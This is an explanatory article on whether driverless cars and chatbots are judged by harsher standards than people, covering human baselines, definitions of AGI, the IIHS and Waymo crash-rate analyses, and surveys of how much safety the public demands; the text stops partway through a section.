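# Are driverless cars and chatbots held to higher standards than people? Moving goalposts in AI progress

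## What does it mean to hold a machine to a human standard?

Some engineers and commentators complain that the public judges mistakes by driverless cars and chatbots more harshly than the same mistakes by people. The technology columnist John Naughton gave a typical version of this complaint in his Observer column *Biased machines may be easier to fix than biased humans*. He wrote that AI researchers are annoyed that there is a "huge hoo-ha" whenever an autonomous vehicle kills someone, while nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads in crashes involving conventional vehicles. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) described a more recent case. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The stalled cars hurt nobody, but they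 made the local news and a city supervisor called for a hearing, while the deaths of the roughly 115 Americans killed on an average day in crashes with human drivers went unreported.

The complaint about chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, is similar. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle or the wrong answer to a trick question, the exchange circulates as a joke, though plenty of people would have given the same answer.

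However, headlines are weak evidence about standards. Editors cover what is unusual, so a rare kind of death gets more attention than a common one, whatever people think about acceptable risk. The San Francisco case is weaker still, because human drivers don't fail in the same way. Many cars stopped at once because they were all sending a remote team confirmation requests faster than the team could reply, and human drivers had to steer around the cars.

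### Height and movement

People who complain about the standards set for machines tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a machine must perform better than people do before people accept it or count it as a success. The second is that once a machine meets the standard, somebody raises it or replaces it with a different one.

The claim that machines are held to a higher standard than people needs different evidence from the claim that the standard has changed. Testing the first claim means comparing the standard with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same task under specified conditions. Testing the second requires a dated record of what someone asked for before the machine succeeded and what the same person asked for afterwards.

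Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose a city announces that it will allow driverless buses once they crash a tenth as often as its human bus drivers. Ten years later the buses crash half as often as the drivers, and the city still refuses them under the same rule. The city's standard was far above human performance from the start and never changed. Now suppose a teacher says a chatbot will impress her when it spells better than the weakest pupil in her class. When it does, she says that the weakest pupil was never much of a test and that it would have to beat the pupil a quarter of the way up. When it does that too, she names the pupil in the middle. She has raised her standard twice and dismissed two successes, but she has never asked for more than an average child can do.

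A double standard is a stricter bar for a machine than for a person doing the same task, without a relevant difference between them. The city might be able to point to such a difference, since one software fault could affect every bus in the fleet. Moving the goalposts means changing the test or the required level after a machine has met it, so that the success no longer counts. A harder test doesn't always do this. A high jumper who clears two metres and then tries 2.05 still has credit for the two metres, whereas the teacher's chatbot lost all credit for its earlier success. The public argument can also look as if it has shifted when no one has changed position, for example if one critic asks for a machine that plays chess and a different critic, ten years later, asks for one that can hold a conversation.

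### Which human?

"As good as a human" doesn't specify which human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this objection to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The paper argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ in education, culture and available tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to add up abilities. The objection is fair when the phrase is used alone, but it is much weaker once somebody names the people and the task. In practice, writers and regulators compare machines with roughly five kinds of people.

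The least demanding human standard is the average person. In driving, the average includes every driver, even those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on the British rules, describes a careful and competent driver as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who have the skills but do not always take care.

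Lawmakers have chosen the careful and competent driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, in its section headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted global rules under which automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The phrase is open to interpretation, though. The Department for Transport notes that the Dutch vehicle authority, for one assessment it is considering, defines such a driver as somebody good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Most motorists would not qualify. A driving licence does not define the standard either. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020)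 points out that the road test covers basic skills in normal driving but not the moments before a crash, which matter most here.

A trained expert, such as a professional driver or a practising doctor, is a higher standard than a competent person, and the best expert is a higher standard still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the label "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" for systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

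The last standard is an ideal person who never errs, though no such person exists. The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, put forward three standards for automated vehicles, one of which was a human driver "who does not cause a fault accident". Slotkin suspects that the public applies a similar ideal without noticing, because nearly every driver believes they are better than average and so compares the machine with a flattering picture of themselves. "Ideal" can also have a milder meaning, such as a driver who never gets tired or distracted but might still misjudge a gap.

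Whether a machine meets the human standard can depend solely on which person it is compared with. In the table below, where all the numbers are invented, the machine has 15 crashes in ten million miles.

| Compared with | Crashes in ten million miles | Does the machine pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 40 | Yes |
| Careful and competent driver | 20 | Yes |
| Trained expert | 12 | No |
| Best expert | 6 | No |
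| Ideal driver who never errs | 0 | No |

Two people can agree on all the facts about this machine while one calls it much safer than a human driver and the other calls it not yet good enough.

A machine can also be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose a hundred drivers all cover the same distance. Ninety are careful and have 20 crashes per ten million miles, while ten drive drunk or distracted and have 220. The average is 40. A machine with 30 crashes over the same distance would beat that average but drive worse than the ninety careful drivers. Replacing all hundred drivers with it would make the roads safer, but a careful driver who switched to it would take on more risk. It is therefore not necessarily unreasonable for a person to ask for better than average.

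Chatbots raise the same question in terms of percentiles. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposed a scale of performance. The lowest level for an AI system is "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the ability in question, so English writing is judged only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead suggests a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A chatbot that translates Finnish into English clumsily would beat the median of that broader sample,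 because most people in it know no Finnish, but it might come last among people who speak both languages.

Users may also implicitly compare a chatbot with many specialists at once. Someone may ask it about tax law and then a skin rash, and fault each answer by a specialist's standard. No single person could meet that standard in every field. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with one well-educated adult and explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know between them.

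### When is the car driving?

Comparing human and machine drivers also requires knowing which of them was driving. The usual guide is a 2021 standard from the engineering body SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person drives. The car may give warnings or brake for a moment in an emergency. |
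| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person drives, with continuous help on either steering or speed. |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system handles both steering and speed. The person supervises constantly. |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives in certain conditions. The person takes over when it asks. |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives within set limits and needs no human driver there. |
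| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives on all roads and in all conditions. |

The difference that matters most for this subject is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2 the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. A chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that "you are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. At Level 4 the people in the car are passengers, though *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, confines Level 4 to "limited service areas". *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, lists Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, which ordinary buyers can get, as Level 2 and Waymo's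 taxis as Level 4. Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

An automation level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 in town, so "a self-driving car crashed" can describe very different events. NHTSA avoids the term "self-driving" for higher levels of automation, partly because people often use the term for cars that still need an attentive driver.

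A Level 2 crash record reflects a person and a machine driving together, so it reveals little about how well the system would drive alone. The person may have prevented other crashes that the system would have caused, or may have stopped paying attention because the system seemed to be working well. A Level 4 record describes driverless operation, meaning driving by an automated system with no person supervising it, but only on the streets and in the weather in which the company runs its cars. A fair human baseline has to come from similar streets. The British draft principles include this condition and add that the human drivers in the comparison should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which sets the baseline well above the average driver.

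### Benchmarks and AGI

The nearest thing chatbots have to a crash record is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A simple one might be a thousand exam questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. People can take the same benchmark, and their results supply the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines get the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. The comparison is poor if one can use a search engine and the other must work from memory.

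AGI is much harder to test, because its definitions disagree about which tasks count and which people to compare it with. According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use the cognitive range of a well-educated adult as the standard. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skill, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a definition limited to cognitive tasks for leaving out abilities such as locomotion. One test proposed by the psychologist Gary Marcus is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a chatbot without a body would fail however well it reasons.

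So the same system can be AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a case from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

### Four ways to move a goalpost

Suppose someone says a chatbot will have shown mathematical ability when it scores 80 out of 100 on a certain set of school problems. A chatbot then scores 85. People could still withhold credit in at least four ways: they could demand a higher score on the same test, bring in a new test, redefine the ability, or require reliability as well.

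Raising the pass mark from 80 to 95 is the easiest change to spot, because both numbers are on record. It is also the easiest to compare with human performance, because people can take the same hundred-problem test. If most adults score 70, the original mark of 80 was already above their scores.

A change of test is harder to judge. The critic might replace the school problems with new, unpublished ones because the chatbot may have been trained on the old ones. If the new problems are no harder for a person, the standard has changed but is not higher. Whether the critic has also moved the goalposts depends on whether the worry about memorised answers existed before the chatbot scored 85.

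Redefinition means changing what a score is taken to show. Once a machine can solve set problems, a critic may say that this is mere calculation and that mathematical ability always meant finding proofs. This is the pattern behind the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. Similarly, on this view, a car that can drive throughout a city without human help (Level 4) does not "really" drive itself until it can do so on any road and in any weather (Level 5). Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost", and wrote their definition partly to fix its meaning.

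A demand for reliability leaves the test and the definition unchanged but requires the machine to succeed every time. Chatbots may fall short because their answers vary. Burnell and colleagues warn that asking a system to do the same task repeatedly can produce wildly different results. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will get ten right in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Morris and colleagues raised a similar objection to two writers who held that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics but "is not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. That is a sensible requirement for anyone who wants to use the code. But examiners seldom ask a person the same question ten times, and without that measurement nobody can tell whether the requirement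 is higher than the human standard.

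## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

People who complain that driverless cars are judged too harshly assume that the cars drive better than people do. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices in America, repeated the complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, a response to a July 2026 IIHS study. That study is the best evidence so far on whether the assumption is right, and it supports it only for Waymo and only for crashes that don't kill anyone. Deaths are still too rare to compare, and no other company publishes the figures needed to work out a crash rate.

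### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Between July 2021 and December 2024, companies filed 1,692 records about Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves within set limits. Many records described the same crash. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for instance, each reported every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers kept 736 of these after excluding incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car, and two that had no usable description.

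Most of the 736 crashes were trivial, and in 429 of them the automated car was standing still. The three researchers read every description to find the crashes that could fairly be compared with those of human drivers. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed disagreements. They always counted crashes in which an airbag went off, but usually not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 80 crashes police-reportable and another 79 possibly so, and kept both groups, which together make up 22% of the 736.

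Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes. A human was supervising in 25 of them, which leaves 64 in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. For the human baseline, the researchers took police records from the same urban areas and federal estimates of how far people drove there. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. (An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two.) The rates per million miles are:

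- Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.96 = 1.28
- Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06

Waymo's rate was 68% lower (1.28 versus 4.06). The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 64 crashes.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
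| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin is the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, and that figure is based on two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

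Waymo's rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 77% lower in Los Angeles and 76% lower in San Francisco. These figures are rough, since each is based on between two and seven Waymo crashes. When all police-reported crashes are counted, Waymo's lead looks much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix. A likely reason is that police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes by human drivers. Injury crashes made up more than half of the police-reported total there, compared with less than a third in Phoenix. Drivers had to report damage above $1,000 around San Francisco and above $300 in Phoenix.

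Across all four areas, Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles. That is 81% lower than the rate of 1.49 for human drivers. The reports on another seven crashes did not give the severity of any injury. If all seven were counted as injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 72% lower.

Waymo's cars had single-vehicle crashes 85% less often than human drivers. Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead and are hit from behind at the same rate, 0.43 per million miles, because each rear-end crash between two of them counts once in each category. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice (0.04 per million miles, or 91% lower) and were hit from behind 13 times (0.26, or 40% lower), though the 40% difference could be chance. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but there were only three of these crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere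 from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

### Counting the same crashes on both sides

The answer depends on reading hundreds of crash descriptions, because companies have had to report minor crashes that human drivers usually don't. Until June 2025 companies had to report any physical contact, and one reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does enough damage, and IIHS points out that many don't report it even then, in some cases to keep their insurance premiums down. By one federal estimate, more than half of all American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police.

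Counting every incident for the cars but only police-reported crashes for people would make Waymo look almost twice as crash-prone as a human driver instead of a third as crash-prone. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents of any kind in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles, against 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for people. (A rougher method, dividing 1.28 by the 22% share for all companies, gives 5.8, which is also above the human rate.) But if the police hear about no more than half of people's crashes, the full human rate is at least 8.1, which is higher than Waymo's.

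The study's weak point is that the researchers had to rely on their judgement, often using vague or partly redacted descriptions. But only large errors would change the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Waymo's count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they considered too minor.

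Across all companies, the reports mentioned some police involvement in 16% of the incidents that the researchers had set aside. As a partial check, adding 16% of Waymo's 308 set-aside incidents to its count would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers felt sure about would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

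### Waymo's own figures

The IIHS data stop at the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of its present distance. On 24 September 2026 Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas, including Atlanta, up to the end of June. It calculated that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, regardless of fault. These were still the newest figures on Waymo's safety data hub in late November. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is roughly 182 injury crashes over the full distance, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate.

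Waymo takes its crash data from the same federal reports, but it counts outcomes that are hard to miss, such as an injury or an airbag going off, instead of judging each incident. For human drivers, it uses police records. It raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

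Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's would be 74% below it. The adjustment for location matters more, at least in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury rate there at 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two baselines, but in San Francisco it only raises 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues' baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to dense city streets, where people crash more often.

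Waymo's choice is arguably fairer, because its cars were using those streets. But with it, the 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on a model of where people crash. Against the IIHS baseline, corrected for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 64%.

The reduction in crashes also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 Waymo expected from human drivers, and 88 injury crashes in rear-end collisions, compared with an expected 169. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a review of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often at a red light or stop sign. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious. One car that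 was not cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto one in the rain and stopped in the right-hand lane. Two other vehicles collided as one tried to get round it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The crash descriptions come from Waymo, so they may favour its cars.

### What independent experts dispute

Some researchers think "safer than humans" goes too far. One told Northeastern Global News (2025) that Waymo's car seemed no more deadly than a human-driven one, but that calling it safer was "a leap". Zipper (2026) collected several more objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Both articles came out before the IIHS study, which answers part of the criticism.

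Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controls what it releases. The IIHS researchers don't work for Waymo, and companies must file the crash reports. The mileage still comes from Waymo, but the company would have to have overstated it more than threefold to eliminate a 68% difference.

Liu's other objection, that Waymo's cars mostly keep to streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, is harder to dismiss. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways but couldn't match the remaining roads by speed. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets may therefore explain some of the gap, especially for injuries.

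Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers. This lowers the injury figures because an empty car has no occupants to injure, but it can't explain why crashes that set off an airbag are also 82% rarer by Waymo's count. Koopman would also restart the mileage count after each major software update, since miles driven by an old version are a poor guide to a new one. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses.

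Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants Waymo to disclose how much its remote staff help the cars. This help is not a serious problem for comparing crash rates, because it is part of the service that passengers use. It would become a serious problem if Waymo spread the same staff over many more cars and people kept citing the old crash record.

### Deaths

These figures don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Deaths are rare per mile even with human drivers, so a comparison requires a very large number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was lower than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

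Write F for the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which for a tiny F is very close to e^(−Fn). If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, F would be 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000. A death-free run becomes convincing once cars that deadly would have only a 1-in-20 chance of managing it:

e^(−Fn) = 1/20, so n = ln(20) ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

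For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 4 million miles, which is why researchers can already say something definite about injuries.

A single death ends a run of death-free miles, and measuring a death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below some limit. For a fleet about as deadly as people, Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will be possible at around 2 billion miles. Waymo's total was 170 million miles in December 2025, according to Understanding AI. The company added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace it would take another eight and a half years to reach 2 billion, though its fleet is growing.

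Waymo's 271 million miles included fatal crashes, so they can't be compared directly with RAND's 275 million death-free miles. Zipper reported in January 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that it was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car.

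Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared this record with the national one. Waymo's rate was two deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, which is worse than the national rate of about one per 80 million. But two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo is more or less safe than human drivers. The 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal crash in 18 million miles to one in about 520 million.

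The comparison is also uneven because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the San Francisco death counts in full against Waymo even though its car was one of several in the line. The IIHS data allow a more even comparison because Teoh and colleagues counted every human driver involved in a fatal crash. They found 4,895 such involvements, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.8 involvements in fatal crashes over 127 million miles, and Waymo had two. This fairer baseline puts Waymo slightly ahead instead of slightly behind, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Leaving out Waymo's two crashes because its cars were not to blame would be unfair unless blameless human drivers were also left out of the baseline.

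Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death by June 2026, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. At most about three of the crashes it counted were therefore fatal, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get the police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

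The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not imply a 95% reduction in deaths. If Waymo's three serious crashes include both known fatal ones, two-thirds of its serious crashes killed someone, compared with roughly one in ten for human drivers.

### Companies that publish no mileage

American driverless car companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo has published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Without mileage, a crash count can't be used to compare risk. For example, Teoh and colleagues judged ten of Zoox's crashes at least possibly police-reportable. That would be 2 per million miles if Zoox's cars had driven 5 million miles, and 20 per million if they had driven half a million.

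Tesla is even harder to assess, because it removes almost all the important details from its crash reports. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026, but that could mean either safe driving or very little driving. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data.

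Waymo's record can't fill these gaps, because each company writes its own software and chooses its own sensors and streets, so two cars at the same automation level may drive very differently. Even Waymo's own results may change when it moves onto motorways or into cities with snow.

Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco in some of the same years as Waymo, and its known crash record looks worse. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported incidents at least possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. In October 2023 another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of her and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that month, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

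## How much safer than a human driver do people want a driverless car to be?

Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Researchers in China, South Korea and the United States have studied how safe driverless cars would have to be to satisfy the public, mostly by surveying people who had never ridden in one. Respondents wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, by a factor of four or five in the Asian surveys. But they also wanted human drivers to be much safer than they really are, so a double standard explains at most part of the demand.

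### Four to five times as safe

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent inferred how much safer people want a driverless car to be by comparing two groups, rather than by asking directly. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human driving or a future in which driverless cars did the everyday driving. The researchers collected 549 usable responses from South Korea and 499 from China.

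Everyone first read how many people die on the roads in their own country, in the United States and worldwide. They then rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The death rates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. For each rate, Liu and colleagues counted the share of people who chose "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and then fitted a curve through those shares. For South Korea, with r as a person's yearly risk of dying on the road, the curves were:

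- Human driving: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(r) − 0.891
- Driverless cars: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(r) − 0.752

Setting the share to 0.5 and solving for r gives the risk that half of the respondents would accept. That risk is about 1 in 100,000 for human driving (ln(r) ≈ −11.5) and about 0.22 in 100,000 for driverless cars (ln(r) ≈ −13.0). Driverless cars would therefore have to be about 4.6 times as safe as an acceptable human driver for half of the Koreans to accept them. The Chinese figure was 4.3.

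The multiple depends on how many people have to be satisfied. In South Korea, the multiple for deaths was 3.0 for a risk that 30% would accept and 8.7 for a risk that 80% would accept. Averaged over that range, it was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, so "four to five times as safe" is a rough summary of the results for deaths. The averages for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and the average for crashes that only damaged property was 3.5 in both countries.

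A large multiple can also come from a fairly small difference of opinion. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the Korean curves show 50% of people accepting human driving and 35% accepting driverless cars. Closing that gap would take a nearly fivefold cut in the risk from driverless cars, because people's answers changed little with the risk. Halving that risk would win over only about 7 more people in every 100. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to judge very small numbers. If that made respondents' answers less sensitive to risk, it would have inflated the multiple.

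As a check, the researchers asked 137 Korean students to rate the acceptability of the risk of riding in a human-driven taxi, on a scale from 1 to 10. Another 120 Koreans rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The average was 4.6 in both groups. A different group gave an average of 4.0 to a self-driving taxi that was only as safe as the human driver, so the fivefold cut in risk raised the rating by about half a point. The matching averages fit the survey result, but Liu and colleagues tested no multiple between one and five or above five, so a threefold or tenfold improvement might have matched the human-driven taxi's rating too.

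### Most respondents rejected human driving too

Liu and colleagues also compared the acceptable risks with actual road deaths, a comparison that has received less attention than the 4-to-5 figure. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 people.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Deaths half would accept from human driving | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Deaths half would accept from driverless cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
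| Actual deaths ÷ acceptable deaths, human driving | 8 | 90 |
| Actual deaths ÷ acceptable deaths, driverless cars | 38 | 376 |

Half of the Korean respondents would accept driverless cars only if the roads became 38 times safer than they are. But they would want the roads to be about 8 times safer even with people driving, so only a factor of four or five depends on a machine doing the driving. In China, dissatisfaction with driving in general accounts for even more of the demand for safety. The fitted curves suggest that at the actual death rate, only about 24% of the Koreans would accept human driving and 15% would accept driverless cars, compared with 14% and 8% of the Chinese.

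This discontent also exists outside East Asia and goes back decades. Liu and colleagues cite studies from 1978 and 2016 in which ordinary people wanted the risk from motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower.

About three-quarters of the Korean respondents held a driving licence, so many of those who called the risk of human driving unacceptable presumably still drive every week because they need to get to work. Respondents who call the risk of driverless cars unacceptable may likewise still ride in them, so the 4-to-5 figure is a poor forecast of how safe the cars must be before people use them.

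### What Americans ask of a taxi

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans this question more directly. They ran three studies with 4,566 people, and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. In the first study, 1,745 people used a slider to set the lowest level of safety at which they would take a ride. Half were asked about a driverless Uber or Lyft, and half about one with a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. A setting of 10% meant a driver that avoided 10% of the crashes that average drivers have.

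Only 11% of people would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver, a threshold that RAND researchers had considered for allowing such cars on the road. Even fewer would ride with a human driver who was 10% safer than average. Taken literally, the answers mean that about nine in ten Americans would refuse a ride with an ordinary taxi driver. A double standard appeared only at higher levels of safety. When the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average, clearly more people would ride with a human than with a machine.

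Shariff and colleagues suspect that the reversal at the bottom of the scale comes from a few driverless-car enthusiasts. In their second study, 19 people would ride in a driverless car even if it ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, while only one person would ride with a human driver that bad.

The second and third studies used percentiles, so a setting of 75 meant a driver safer than 75% of American drivers. The 1,925 participants in the third study required, on average, the 79th percentile for a driverless car and the 68th for a human driver. The 11-point difference is too large to be chance, but percentiles can't be converted into numbers of crashes without knowing how crashes are spread among drivers. If a small minority of dangerous drivers cause most crashes, drivers at the 68th and 79th percentiles may crash almost equally rarely. The American result therefore neither confirms nor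 contradicts the factor of four or five from Asia.

### Better than average

People may expect driverless cars to be very safe because they think highly of their own driving. Most people rate themselves above average at common tasks, which is called the better-than-average effect. In the first American study, the median respondent thought 66% of crashes would be avoided if everyone drove as they did.

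That figure is more plausible than it looks. A few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, so most drivers could crash half as often as the average, and each of them could truthfully say that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. The slider also didn't let people say they were worse than average. The percentile question in the second study is stronger evidence, because only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median respondent chose the 76th percentile, so about half of the sample placed themselves in the safest quarter.

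People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer driverless cars, and this link was stronger than the link with age or sex. Drivers might reasonably want a car at least as safe as they are, but the link could also arise because, for example, some people choose high numbers on any slider.

Shariff and colleagues tested this with an experiment in their third study. Half of the participants read about the better-than-average effect, with examples from physical attractiveness, teaching ability and driving, and the other half read nothing. Everyone then rated their own driving and set a minimum standard for either a human driver or a driverless car.

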